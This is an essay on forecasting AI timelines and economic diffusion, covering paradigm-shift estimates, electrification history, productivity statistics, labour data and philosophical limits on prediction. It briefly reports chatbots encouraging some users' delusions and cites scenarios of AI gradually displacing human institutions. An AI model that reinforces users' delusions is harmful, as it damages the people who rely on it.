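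One of LeCun's older arguments uses the same arithmetic as Schaeffer's. If a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps. This would be a severe limit if the error rate were fixed and mistakes were final. In practice, models have become more accurate and learned to correct many of their errors, and the best can now complete software tasks that take a person about a week. The complaint about learning has held up better, since developers normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, and the model does not keep learning from its work as an employee does.

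In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the sceptics' premise for the sake of argument and asks how large a shift they have in mind. LeCun's position seems to require one on the scale of the transformer, which was then nine years old. Marcus's seems to require one closer to the scale of deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. Alexander then estimates the wait for such a shift using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more.

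The rule follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between two shifts. If *t* years have passed since the last one, then:

chance of waiting more than *s* further years = *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

The chance is one half when *s* equals *t*, so the median wait is nine years for a shift like the transformer and sixteen for one like deep learning. It is three quarters when *s* is a third of *t*, so there is a 25% chance that the shift comes within three years in the first case and a little over five in the second. Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to assume that advanced AI is far off.

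### Testing the estimate

The essay does not mention that the same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as important as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as important as deep learning. The results also depend heavily on which events count. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the reasoning methods of 2024, and if those are as important as the transformer, the median wait falls to two years. Marcus has argued that models that write and run code are already the kind of hybrid he wants. If he is right, part of the shift has already happened.

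Lindy's law is also only one possible starting point. If shifts arrive at a steady rate, with an average gap of *m* years, the time since the last one is irrelevant:

chance of waiting more than *s* further years = e^(−*s*/*m*)

Alexander lists four paradigm shifts since 1950 that were at least as large as the transformer: neural networks, the multilayer perceptron of 1967, deep learning and the transformer itself. That is an average of one every 19 years, or one every 38 years if only neural networks and deep learning were large enough to count.

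| Assumption | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy, counting from reasoning models | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Lindy, counting from the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Lindy, counting from deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Steady rate, four shifts since 1950 | 5 years | 13 years | 26 years |
| Steady rate, two shifts since 1950 | 11 years | 26 years | 53 years |

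All five rows show a real chance of a shift within about a decade, so Alexander's main point holds, but his precise figures deserve little weight. They also apply only if one shift is enough for advanced AI. If it needs two in succession, at the steady rate of one every 19 years, the chance reaches 25% after about 18 years instead of about five.

Alexander expects things to go faster than Lindy's law suggests because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously. If research effort grows by 20% a year and the law applies to effort instead of calendar time, the wait for a 25% chance of another shift like the transformer falls from three years to about 1.3, and the wait for a 50% chance falls from nine years to about 3.2. If the next shift takes nearly three times as much effort as the last, the wait for a 25% chance returns to three years. Ideas for improving chips did get harder to find,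 but nobody knows whether the same is true of AI paradigms.

The extra researchers may not be looking for a new paradigm. Alexander himself argues that laboratories will not risk one while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have before growth resumes from where it stopped. He also thinks that, because the data centres now exist, a new method would spread faster than the transformer, which took five years to lead to ChatGPT. This is another version of the successive S-curves argument. It is plausible if someone has already devised a workable replacement, but much less so if nobody has thought of one yet.

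### A sudden replacement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with the sceptics that language models will not be enough, but he expects somebody to find a much better learning method eventually. He argued in 2025 that the human brain shows such a method exists, and that its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Training a system to human level with a similar method might take a thousand times less computing power than developers used for language models in 2022.

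Byrnes thinks the change would be abrupt because the two kinds of system learn differently. A language model gets close to human performance quickly by imitating human-written text. A system that learns from scratch has to develop its abilities without that shortcut and looks useless for most of the process, but nothing in particular stops it at human level. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself and went far beyond the best human players. He estimates that going from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability would take between zero and two years, and at most about thirty person-years of further research. Since the hardware would be cheap, tens of thousands of groups could build such systems, so monitoring large data centres would achieve little.

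The usual objection is that if such a valuable method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but notes that people could have made Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases years earlier. He also expected language models to help only a little in finding the method, as research aids comparable to search engines, but AI's recent record in mathematics makes that harder to believe.

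His hardware estimate is the weakest part of the case. Storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about three thousand times the memory of a good gaming card, the sort of machine he thinks could be enough. A better design might not need a number for every connection, but nobody has demonstrated one.

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical parallel to what Byrnes fears, since they relied on a newly discovered phenomenon and worked only above a critical mass. Breaks of that size are rare, so his scenario should not be a central forecast without strong evidence about the method itself. But forecasters could not predict such a break from a chart of language models' progress, just as they could not have predicted aeroplanes from the speed records of Atlantic ships. They would have to track what alternatives to language models can do on small problems,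 and how quickly they learn to do it.

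## From technical capability to effects on society

A new learning method could raise AI's capabilities far above their trend and still change little outside the laboratory for years. Someone has to turn the method into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations usually have to rearrange their work before the effects are large enough to show in national statistics. Economists call the spread of a technology into use *diffusion*.

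In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path from technical capability to effects on society into four stages and lists what limits the speed of each. The table adapts his list and adds the measured effect as a fifth stage.

| Step | Example from AI | Usual measure | What delays or redirects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into one approach |
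| Product | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials of how much it helps users | Unreliable results, details of real jobs |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety worries |
| Reorganised work | A firm that redesigns jobs around AI | Studies of firms | Old equipment and routines, laws, professional norms |
| Measured effect | More output per hour | National accounts | Offsetting changes, investment that statistics miss |

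Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. A model that passes the bar exam may be of little use to a law firm, because lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. The steps can also delay each other. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but could only put the cars there once they were fairly safe.

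Doubts about each step add up quickly. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure of an invention by some date and gives each of the four later steps an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the final effect is then 0.95 × 0.8^4, or about 39%.

### How electricity reached the factory floor

The electrification of American factories is the best-studied example of a long delay. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan produced practical light bulbs in 1879, and Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. In 1900 only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Neither share reached half until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used these figures in 1990 to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity, as Pethokoukis recounts in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023).

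A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. When factories adopted electricity, they at first kept the shafts and replaced only the engine, or used several motors that each drove a group of machines. The big gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor, which was called *unit drive*. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines placed in the order of the work, and managers could alter one section without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judged that the extra output from each unit of labour and capital mattered more than the savings in energy.

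*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay in electrification to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100 a day to run, an electric one costs $70, and paying for the construction of either adds $40 a day. For an owner who already has a steam factory, switching would raise the daily cost from $100 to $110, so it makes sense to keep the old factory. A firm that needs a new factory anyway would choose electricity, at $110 a day instead of $140 for steam. The better technology therefore spreads only as fast as old factories wear out or industry expands.

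Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over that decade, total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital) grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades of growth below 1% a year.

Better motors explain only part of this. Political changes freed power companies from town governments and let them build regional networks, which made electricity cheaper. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Relative to prices, industrial wages were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so firms had more reason to reorganise their factories and hold on to experienced workers.

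Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, and David and Wright take this breadth as a sign of common causes, including electricity. But the economist Richard Langlois, in a passage from his 2023 book quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), gives more credit to America's willingness to let new businesses destroy old ones. Factory-level data could help settle the matter, but the original census returns no longer exist, so *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses state records from North Carolina instead. On either account, someone in 1900 who knew everything about motors would still have needed to forecast immigration law and the regulation of power companies to predict this growth.

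### Why measured productivity can fall first

Reorganising work takes effort that official statistics largely miss. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show how this can make productivity appear to fall even when a new technology is working well. Suppose a firm's 100 workers each make one unit of goods a day. The firm adopts AI and assigns ten of them to rewrite its procedures, tidy its data and train their colleagues. If the other 90 still make one unit each, measured output per worker falls by 10%, because the ten workers' output isn't counted.

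| | Before | During the change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods made per day | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

During the change, measured productivity falls by 10%, although ten people are building something valuable. If they had been building a machine, statisticians would have counted their work as investment, but national accounts mostly leave out new procedures and skills. The error later reverses, because part of the extra output is a return on that earlier work, but the accounts don't include it as an asset and so record the whole gain as a rise in productivity. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

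Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to computer hardware and software in the United States. With the missing investment included, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. They estimated the missing investment from stock prices, reasoning that investors who pay more for a firm than its recorded assets are worth must be paying for unrecorded assets. The same method would give wrong estimates for AI today if share prices contain a bubble.

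Given the J-curve, the lack of a productivity boom so far is not a good reason to dismiss AI, but the curve is no reason to expect a boom either. A technology whose gains never justify the effort of adopting it produces the same early dip, and the two cases look alike until the later gains appear or fail to appear.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor built a general account of AI on this kind of history in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when researchers develop it, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to influence them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which a company develops AI far beyond human ability in relative isolation.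 In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, progress depends on feedback from people who use AI for real work.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject technological determinism. They argue that powerful technologies regularly have social effects that nobody can work out from the technology alone, so "normal" does not mean dull or predictable, as many readers assumed. Few observers expected AI companions to become so popular, or chatbots to encourage some users' delusions. Many expected large-scale election manipulation with AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor found had not happened. They decline to guess what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even assuming the technology stops improving. They think technical progress is easier to predict. A 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the AI systems of the following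 years remarkably well, but he later conceded that it had described their social effects badly.

They argue that if nobody can foresee the effects, governments should concentrate on *resilience*, the ability to notice problems and respond quickly, and should help people adopt AI where it is useful.

The theory is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. Their position is consistent, but it means only evidence about adoption and its effects can count against the theory, and they expect those effects to take decades. They also wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. METR's finding a year later that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic makes that judgment look too confident. They would answer that faster progress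 in the laboratory does not remove obstacles outside it. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

### The case for faster diffusion

Gradual early effects do not prove that AI will behave like earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from this.

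Electricity could spread only as fast as power stations and wires were built, while a chatbot can reach anyone with a phone. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of working-age American adults used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Three years after the first mass-market versions, the comparable figures were about 20% for the personal computer and 30% for the internet. By December 2026, more than a billion people used AI, and AI companies' revenue had exceeded most forecasts.

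Narayanan objects that counting users exaggerates the change. He cites an earlier estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The effect on output per hour is roughly:

gain in productivity = share of work hours with AI × time saved in those hours

If workers use AI for 3.5% of their hours and it saves a quarter of the time on that work, the overall gain is less than 0.9%. The share of hours has grown since then. Bick and colleagues put it at 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% nine months later. At that pace, it would pass 10% in the second half of 2027, but the total gain would be only about 2.5%.

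Some delays are easy to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after the first ones appeared. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason, and their use rose dramatically. This took only a software change, whereas factory owners in 1900 had to install new motors to adopt unit drive.

The most important argument for fast adoption is that AI could do the work of adoption itself. An AI agent might rewrite a company's software, document its procedures and train its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that AI with truly human abilities would be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, since it could read the company's records within minutes and share what it learned with every copy of itself. He took slow adoption as a sign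 that the models of the time still lacked important abilities. New firms could speed adoption further because, like the builders of new factories in the 1920s, they have no old routines to replace. Firms made up largely of software agents would also not need to build a factory.

Patel's argument is persuasive about advanced AI but much less so about current systems, which failed Epoch AI's trial of ordinary office work. Some delays would remain even with very capable agents. An agent can draft a new procedure for a hospital, but it cannot approve the procedure on the regulator's behalf or make two departments agree on who loses staff. Physical work can also be a limit. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), 637 American and British scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses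 had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk, as Weitzman's bottleneck would predict.

### What economists expect

How much these delays matter is largely a question for economists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey was unusually detailed and took eight hours on average.

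Participants considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, which comes close to advanced AI, it is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

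The median economist's forecasts were as follows:

| | Around 2025 | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Adults count as part of the labour force if they have a job or are looking for one. People who give up looking no longer count as unemployed, so the size of the labour force is a better measure of lost jobs than the unemployment rate. Economists expected unemployment to be only 6% in 2050 even after rapid AI progress, but they expected 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force, compared with 59.2% after slow progress. Among 270 million adults, that gap of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which Karger and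 colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI.

AI experts expected faster growth, 5.3% a year by 2050, if AI progress is rapid. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% a year that some explosive-growth models allow.

These forecasts are weaker evidence for slow diffusion than they seem. When economists explained their forecasts in writing, they most often cited the delays that followed electrification, cars and personal computers, so their agreement is not independent evidence that AI will follow the same pattern. The survey form also displayed past data prominently, which may have drawn answers towards past trends. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey.

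### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance (a measure of spread) of the economists' forecasts for GDP growth in 2030. About 84% of the variance came from uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounted for only 0.3%.

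A rough calculation shows why the last figure is so small. A quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 20% or more, and another quarter put it below 7%. Rapid progress raises the median growth forecast by about one percentage point, so a 13-point difference in its probability changes the forecast by only about 0.13 points. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

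The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. This probably matters little, since their median growth forecasts differ by only 0.6 points. The rapid scenario is a bigger problem because it is open-ended. One economist may have pictured AI that is slightly better than people and another may have pictured AI that is vastly better, and the method would also count this as disagreement about economic effects. The sample also included few people who expect explosive growth, so Cunningham may still be right about the dispute between economists and AI companies.

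If the economists learned for certain whether AI progress would be rapid, the variance of their 2030 growth forecasts would fall by only about 5% on average, leaving them nearly as unsure about the economy as before. They may be underrating the technology, but they do not assume, as a determinist would, that its effects follow automatically.

### The economy in 2026

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). That growth rate is near the bottom of the range for the previous two years and close to the economists' overall forecast of 2.0%. One year of data cannot rule out faster growth by 2030, and the J-curve implies the official figure may be too low.

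GDP grew much faster in the same quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the construction of AI facilities. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI inside it never makes anyone more productive. Much of this growth therefore reflects investors' expectations of AI rather than its effects on the firms that use it.

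Evidence on jobs centres on young people, because employers can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. The strongest sign of an effect comes from the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Their 2025 study had put the relative decline at 13%, so the gap appears to be growing.

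In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026). Hiring can fall without reducing headcount if fewer employees leave. Suppose ten of a firm's hundred employees normally leave each year and the firm replaces them. If other jobs become scarce and only six leave, the firm can hire 40% fewer people and still have a hundred employees.

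Canadian data raise more doubt that AI caused the decline in youth hiring. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Karger and colleagues write that Humlum and Vestergaard found declines in Denmark like the American ones, but no strong link to whether a young person's employer had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, firms that use it should have cut back most. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Some of the decline in exposed jobs would therefore probably have happened without AI.

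AI has probably reduced openings for beginners in some American occupations. The evidence so far does not show a general loss of jobs, and it is too early to tell whether young people will find other work or fall permanently behind.

### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known failed forecast of job losses from AI came from the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, because it was completely obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists".

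Hinton was partly right about the technology. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. Such programs often did worse on images from other hospitals, so by 2021 they were better than radiologists only at certain tasks and under certain conditions. Software has continued to improve. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because of any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

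Hinton was wrong about the jobs. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when he made his forecast, which he has since withdrawn. American radiology training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025, Deena Mousa reported that year in *Works in Progress*. A doctor who started radiology training in 2016 would have finished around 2021 and found plenty of work.

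Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. If AI halves the time spent interpreting images, the total workload falls by 18%. If faster results then lead doctors to order 22% more scans, and the other work grows in proportion, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. Rules about who may sign a diagnosis and who is liable for mistakes also keep a doctor involved.

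The case of radiology does not prove that other jobs are safe. Radiologists are protected because they do many kinds of work, demand for scans can grow, and the law requires their signature. A worker who spends nearly all day on one task that AI does well, in a market that needs no more of it, has none of these protections. Narayanan himself notes that the internet eliminated much of the employment in some professions, though most carried on. Hinton's mistake was to predict job numbers directly from what AI could do, without asking how hospitals would use it.

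### Naming the social mechanisms

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the same gap in two more elaborate forecasts, in which AI harms humanity gradually. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms that accumulate until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe AI replacing people throughout the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve them. Jedlička objects that both scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that limits the harm, and that hardly anyone in them fights back as people lose their work and influence.

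He asks forecasters to specify *social mechanisms*, meaning recurring processes by which people and institutions affect how a technology spreads and what it does. He discusses several:

- **Interpretation:** people act on what they believe. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause.
- **Mobilisation:** those who lose from AI may form movements, and those who depend on it may form a bloc to defend it. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI.
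- **Lock-in:** path dependence applies to rules as well as machines. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight over the width of railway tracks, and early choices about whether to publish AI models may last in the same way.
- **Divergence:** the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results.
- **Attachment and reactance:** some people may bond with AI companions and defend them, while others resist technology that seems to restrict their freedom.

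Jedlička's most original idea is the *social singularity*, a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of extremely powerful AI. This change redirects AI's development, possibly before such AI exists. One example would be a popular movement that won a ban, which would also be an extreme case of a forecast helping to prevent what it predicts.

Determinist accounts can explain why people often fail to stop a technology, and Jedlička accepts that they identify real physical limits and likely technical paths. He adds how people respond as the technology develops. Social-shaping studies such as Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle also cover these responses, but they describe groups arguing over an existing machine. Jedlička extends the approach to arguments over one that someone has only predicted, which suits AI better.

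The proposal is unfinished as a forecasting method. Jedlička concedes that he offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios and that the timing of social upheavals is very hard to predict. Several of his mechanisms also work in opposite directions. Attachment can explain why people embrace AI and reactance why they reject it, so the list can explain any outcome until a forecaster specifies which mechanism will be stronger, where and why.

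Spelling out a forecast is still useful for finding its hidden assumptions. Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists assumed that hospitals would buy the software, that regulators and insurers would accept a diagnosis without a doctor, and that the number of scans would stay roughly constant. Anyone could have examined those assumptions at the time, and the last already looked doubtful because cheaper and faster imaging had increased demand before.

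Kulveit and colleagues have an answer to the charge that they ignore resistance. They expect governments with AI-run security forces to be able to contain a revolt. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so strikers lose power as AI learns to do their jobs. Much therefore depends on whether people react while they still have leverage. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, reacted early and still did not stop the machines. Some people will very likely resist AI, but anyone who forecasts that they will change its course also needs to explain what power they will have to do so.

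## What expecting surprises implies for a forecast

Unplanned combinations, breaks in trend and unforeseen social responses are good reasons to expect AI to surprise people. A forecaster who accepts this still has to decide whether to change the expected date of advanced AI, the range around that date, or the expected size of its effects.

### Predicting knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future is unpredictable as a matter of logic. He was arguing against *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict the future, which is close to what Bimber called nomological determinism. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) explains his reasoning that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict that growth by scientific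 methods. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation because he could not know what farmers would later learn about producing food.

The argument depends on the claim that we cannot predict future knowledge. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for this claim, from a 1957 preface: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it.

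Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. Students cannot know the right answers to exam questions they can't answer, but that does not prove the exam will contain any such questions. The article accepts from experience, not logic, that unforeseen discoveries will keep changing history. It also mentions that people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set.

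The objection is sound, and its television example is the more useful part for thinking about AI. People can predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. If advanced AI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, Popper's argument rules out describing in detail how it will work, but not forecasting whether or when it will arrive. A forecaster who doesn't know the method has to rely on indirect evidence, such as trends.

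Popper also distrusted trends, which he thought historicists confused with laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Unlike a universal law, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, as von Foerster's population curve did. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, which is not true of any society. Popper did accept conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow".

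### When totals are easier than details

An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a forecaster can sometimes estimate how many research projects will succeed without knowing which ones will or what they will discover. If 1,000 independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, about 100 will succeed, and the total will very probably be between 80 and 120.

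The economist Friedrich Hayek explained the limits of this method in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He argued that averages can replace details only if the outcome does not depend on how the individual parts are connected. In a market or a society it does depend on this, so he thought people could make only "pattern predictions", which describe the general character of what will happen without specifics.

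Suppose all 1,000 projects in the research example use the same new AI tool. If the tool works well, each project has a 15% chance of success, and if it works badly, each has a 5% chance. With even odds on the tool, the average forecast is still 100 successes, but the actual total will be close to either 50 or 150. Adding more projects does not reduce this uncertainty, because they all depend on the same tool.

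### Odds that nobody can calculate

The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) separates two things that people usually call uncertainty. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* quotes his definitions, in which *risk* is uncertainty that people can measure and *uncertainty* proper is the kind they cannot. Knight gives three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the odds for a fair die from general principles. An insurer has to count past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few past decisions resemble this one, and has to estimate.

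The arrival of advanced AI is most like the factory decision. Knight thought probabilities could still be meaningful in such cases. He stressed that businesspeople do judge the odds, and that their actions depend on how confident they are as well as on what they expect. He also thought these cases differed from the others only in degree, since people can always find comparable cases if they are loose enough about what counts as similar.

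Alexander's list of AI paradigm shifts is a loose reference class, because the history of AI doesn't determine which shifts are large enough to count. A statement such as "40% by 2035" is a reasonable way to report a judgment, but it therefore deserves much less trust than a fire insurer's 40%.

### The range widens before it moves

Suppose that advanced AI requires a 100-fold improvement on some measure. Because 2^6.64 is 100, that takes about 6.6 doublings. The wait in years depends on the doubling time, and on whether 100-fold is really the right target:

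| Doubling time | 10-fold needed | 100-fold needed | 10,000-fold needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 2 years | 6.6 | 13.3 | 26.6 |

A forecaster who is certain of the target and of a one-year doubling time expects to wait 6.6 years. If the forecaster instead expects surprises and gives each of the three doubling times a one-third chance, the median wait is still 6.6 years. The chance of arrival within four years rises from zero to one third, and so does the chance of still waiting after ten. The average wait rises slightly, to 7.8 years, because slow progress adds more years than fast progress removes. To shorten the median wait, the forecaster would need a reason to think fast progress more likely than slow.

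Uncertainty about the target widens the range further, from 1.7 years to 26.6. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that even if METR's time horizon keeps growing on trend, nobody knows what task length corresponds to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI about as capable as people.

Some prominent forecasts are about this wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that doubles the speed of scientific progress,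 and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years. He notes that it can be true both that AI may transform the world within a few years and that it will probably take longer.

### New routes and hidden obstacles

Whether a surprise brings AI closer depends on what kind of surprise it is. Suppose researchers are trying three independent routes to advanced AI, each with a 20% chance of success by a given date, and one success is enough:

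chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.8^3 = 49%

Now suppose there is only one route, with three necessary steps, and each has an 80% chance of being finished by that date:

chance that all three are finished = 0.8^3 = 51%

The two forecasts are almost identical, but surprises move them in opposite directions. If somebody discovers a fourth route as promising as the others, the 49% rises to 59%. If a fourth step turns out to be necessary, the 51% falls to 41%.

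These figures assume that the routes are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose all three need cheap computing power, which has a 50% chance of being available. If it is available, each route has a 40% chance of succeeding, and if it isn't, none can work. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 49% to 39%. If all three always succeeded or failed together, it would fall to 20%, the same as for a single route.

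Correlation between necessary steps raises the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose each of three steps has a 95% chance of success when funding is plentiful and a 65% chance when it is scarce, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each step then has an 80% chance overall. If the steps were independent, the chance of completing all three would be 51%, but their shared dependence on funding raises it to 57%. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%. When the steps are instead alternative routes to the same goal, correlation lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Language models and their proposed replacements draw on many of the same chips and investors, so a forecaster who treats them as independent routes is probably too optimistic that at least one will succeed.

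### Sooner, later or larger?

People who expect surprises to make things happen sooner than forecast usually point to past forecasts that were too cautious. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls this mistake "exponential blindness". It cites a University of Pennsylvania preprint which argued that METR's time-horizon trend was an S-curve about to level off. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend.

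If forecasters keep missing in the same direction, that suggests bias, and they should move their median. Surprises alone would not justify that. But the misses are not independent, because most of them concern the same few years of unusually fast progress. Forecasters have also adjusted. Ord reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 in five years. Someone who has already shortened a forecast because of past errors cannot use the same errors to shorten it again.

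Ord expects a longer wait mostly because of hidden steps. AI has repeatedly mastered a benchmark that seemed to be the last hurdle, and then another missing ability has become apparent. Nobody knows how many more there are. Companies also cannot keep increasing their spending on chips at the same rate forever, and most work lacks the automatic checks that helped AI improve at programming and mathematics. For example, Ord says that an AI learning to run a profitable café by trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

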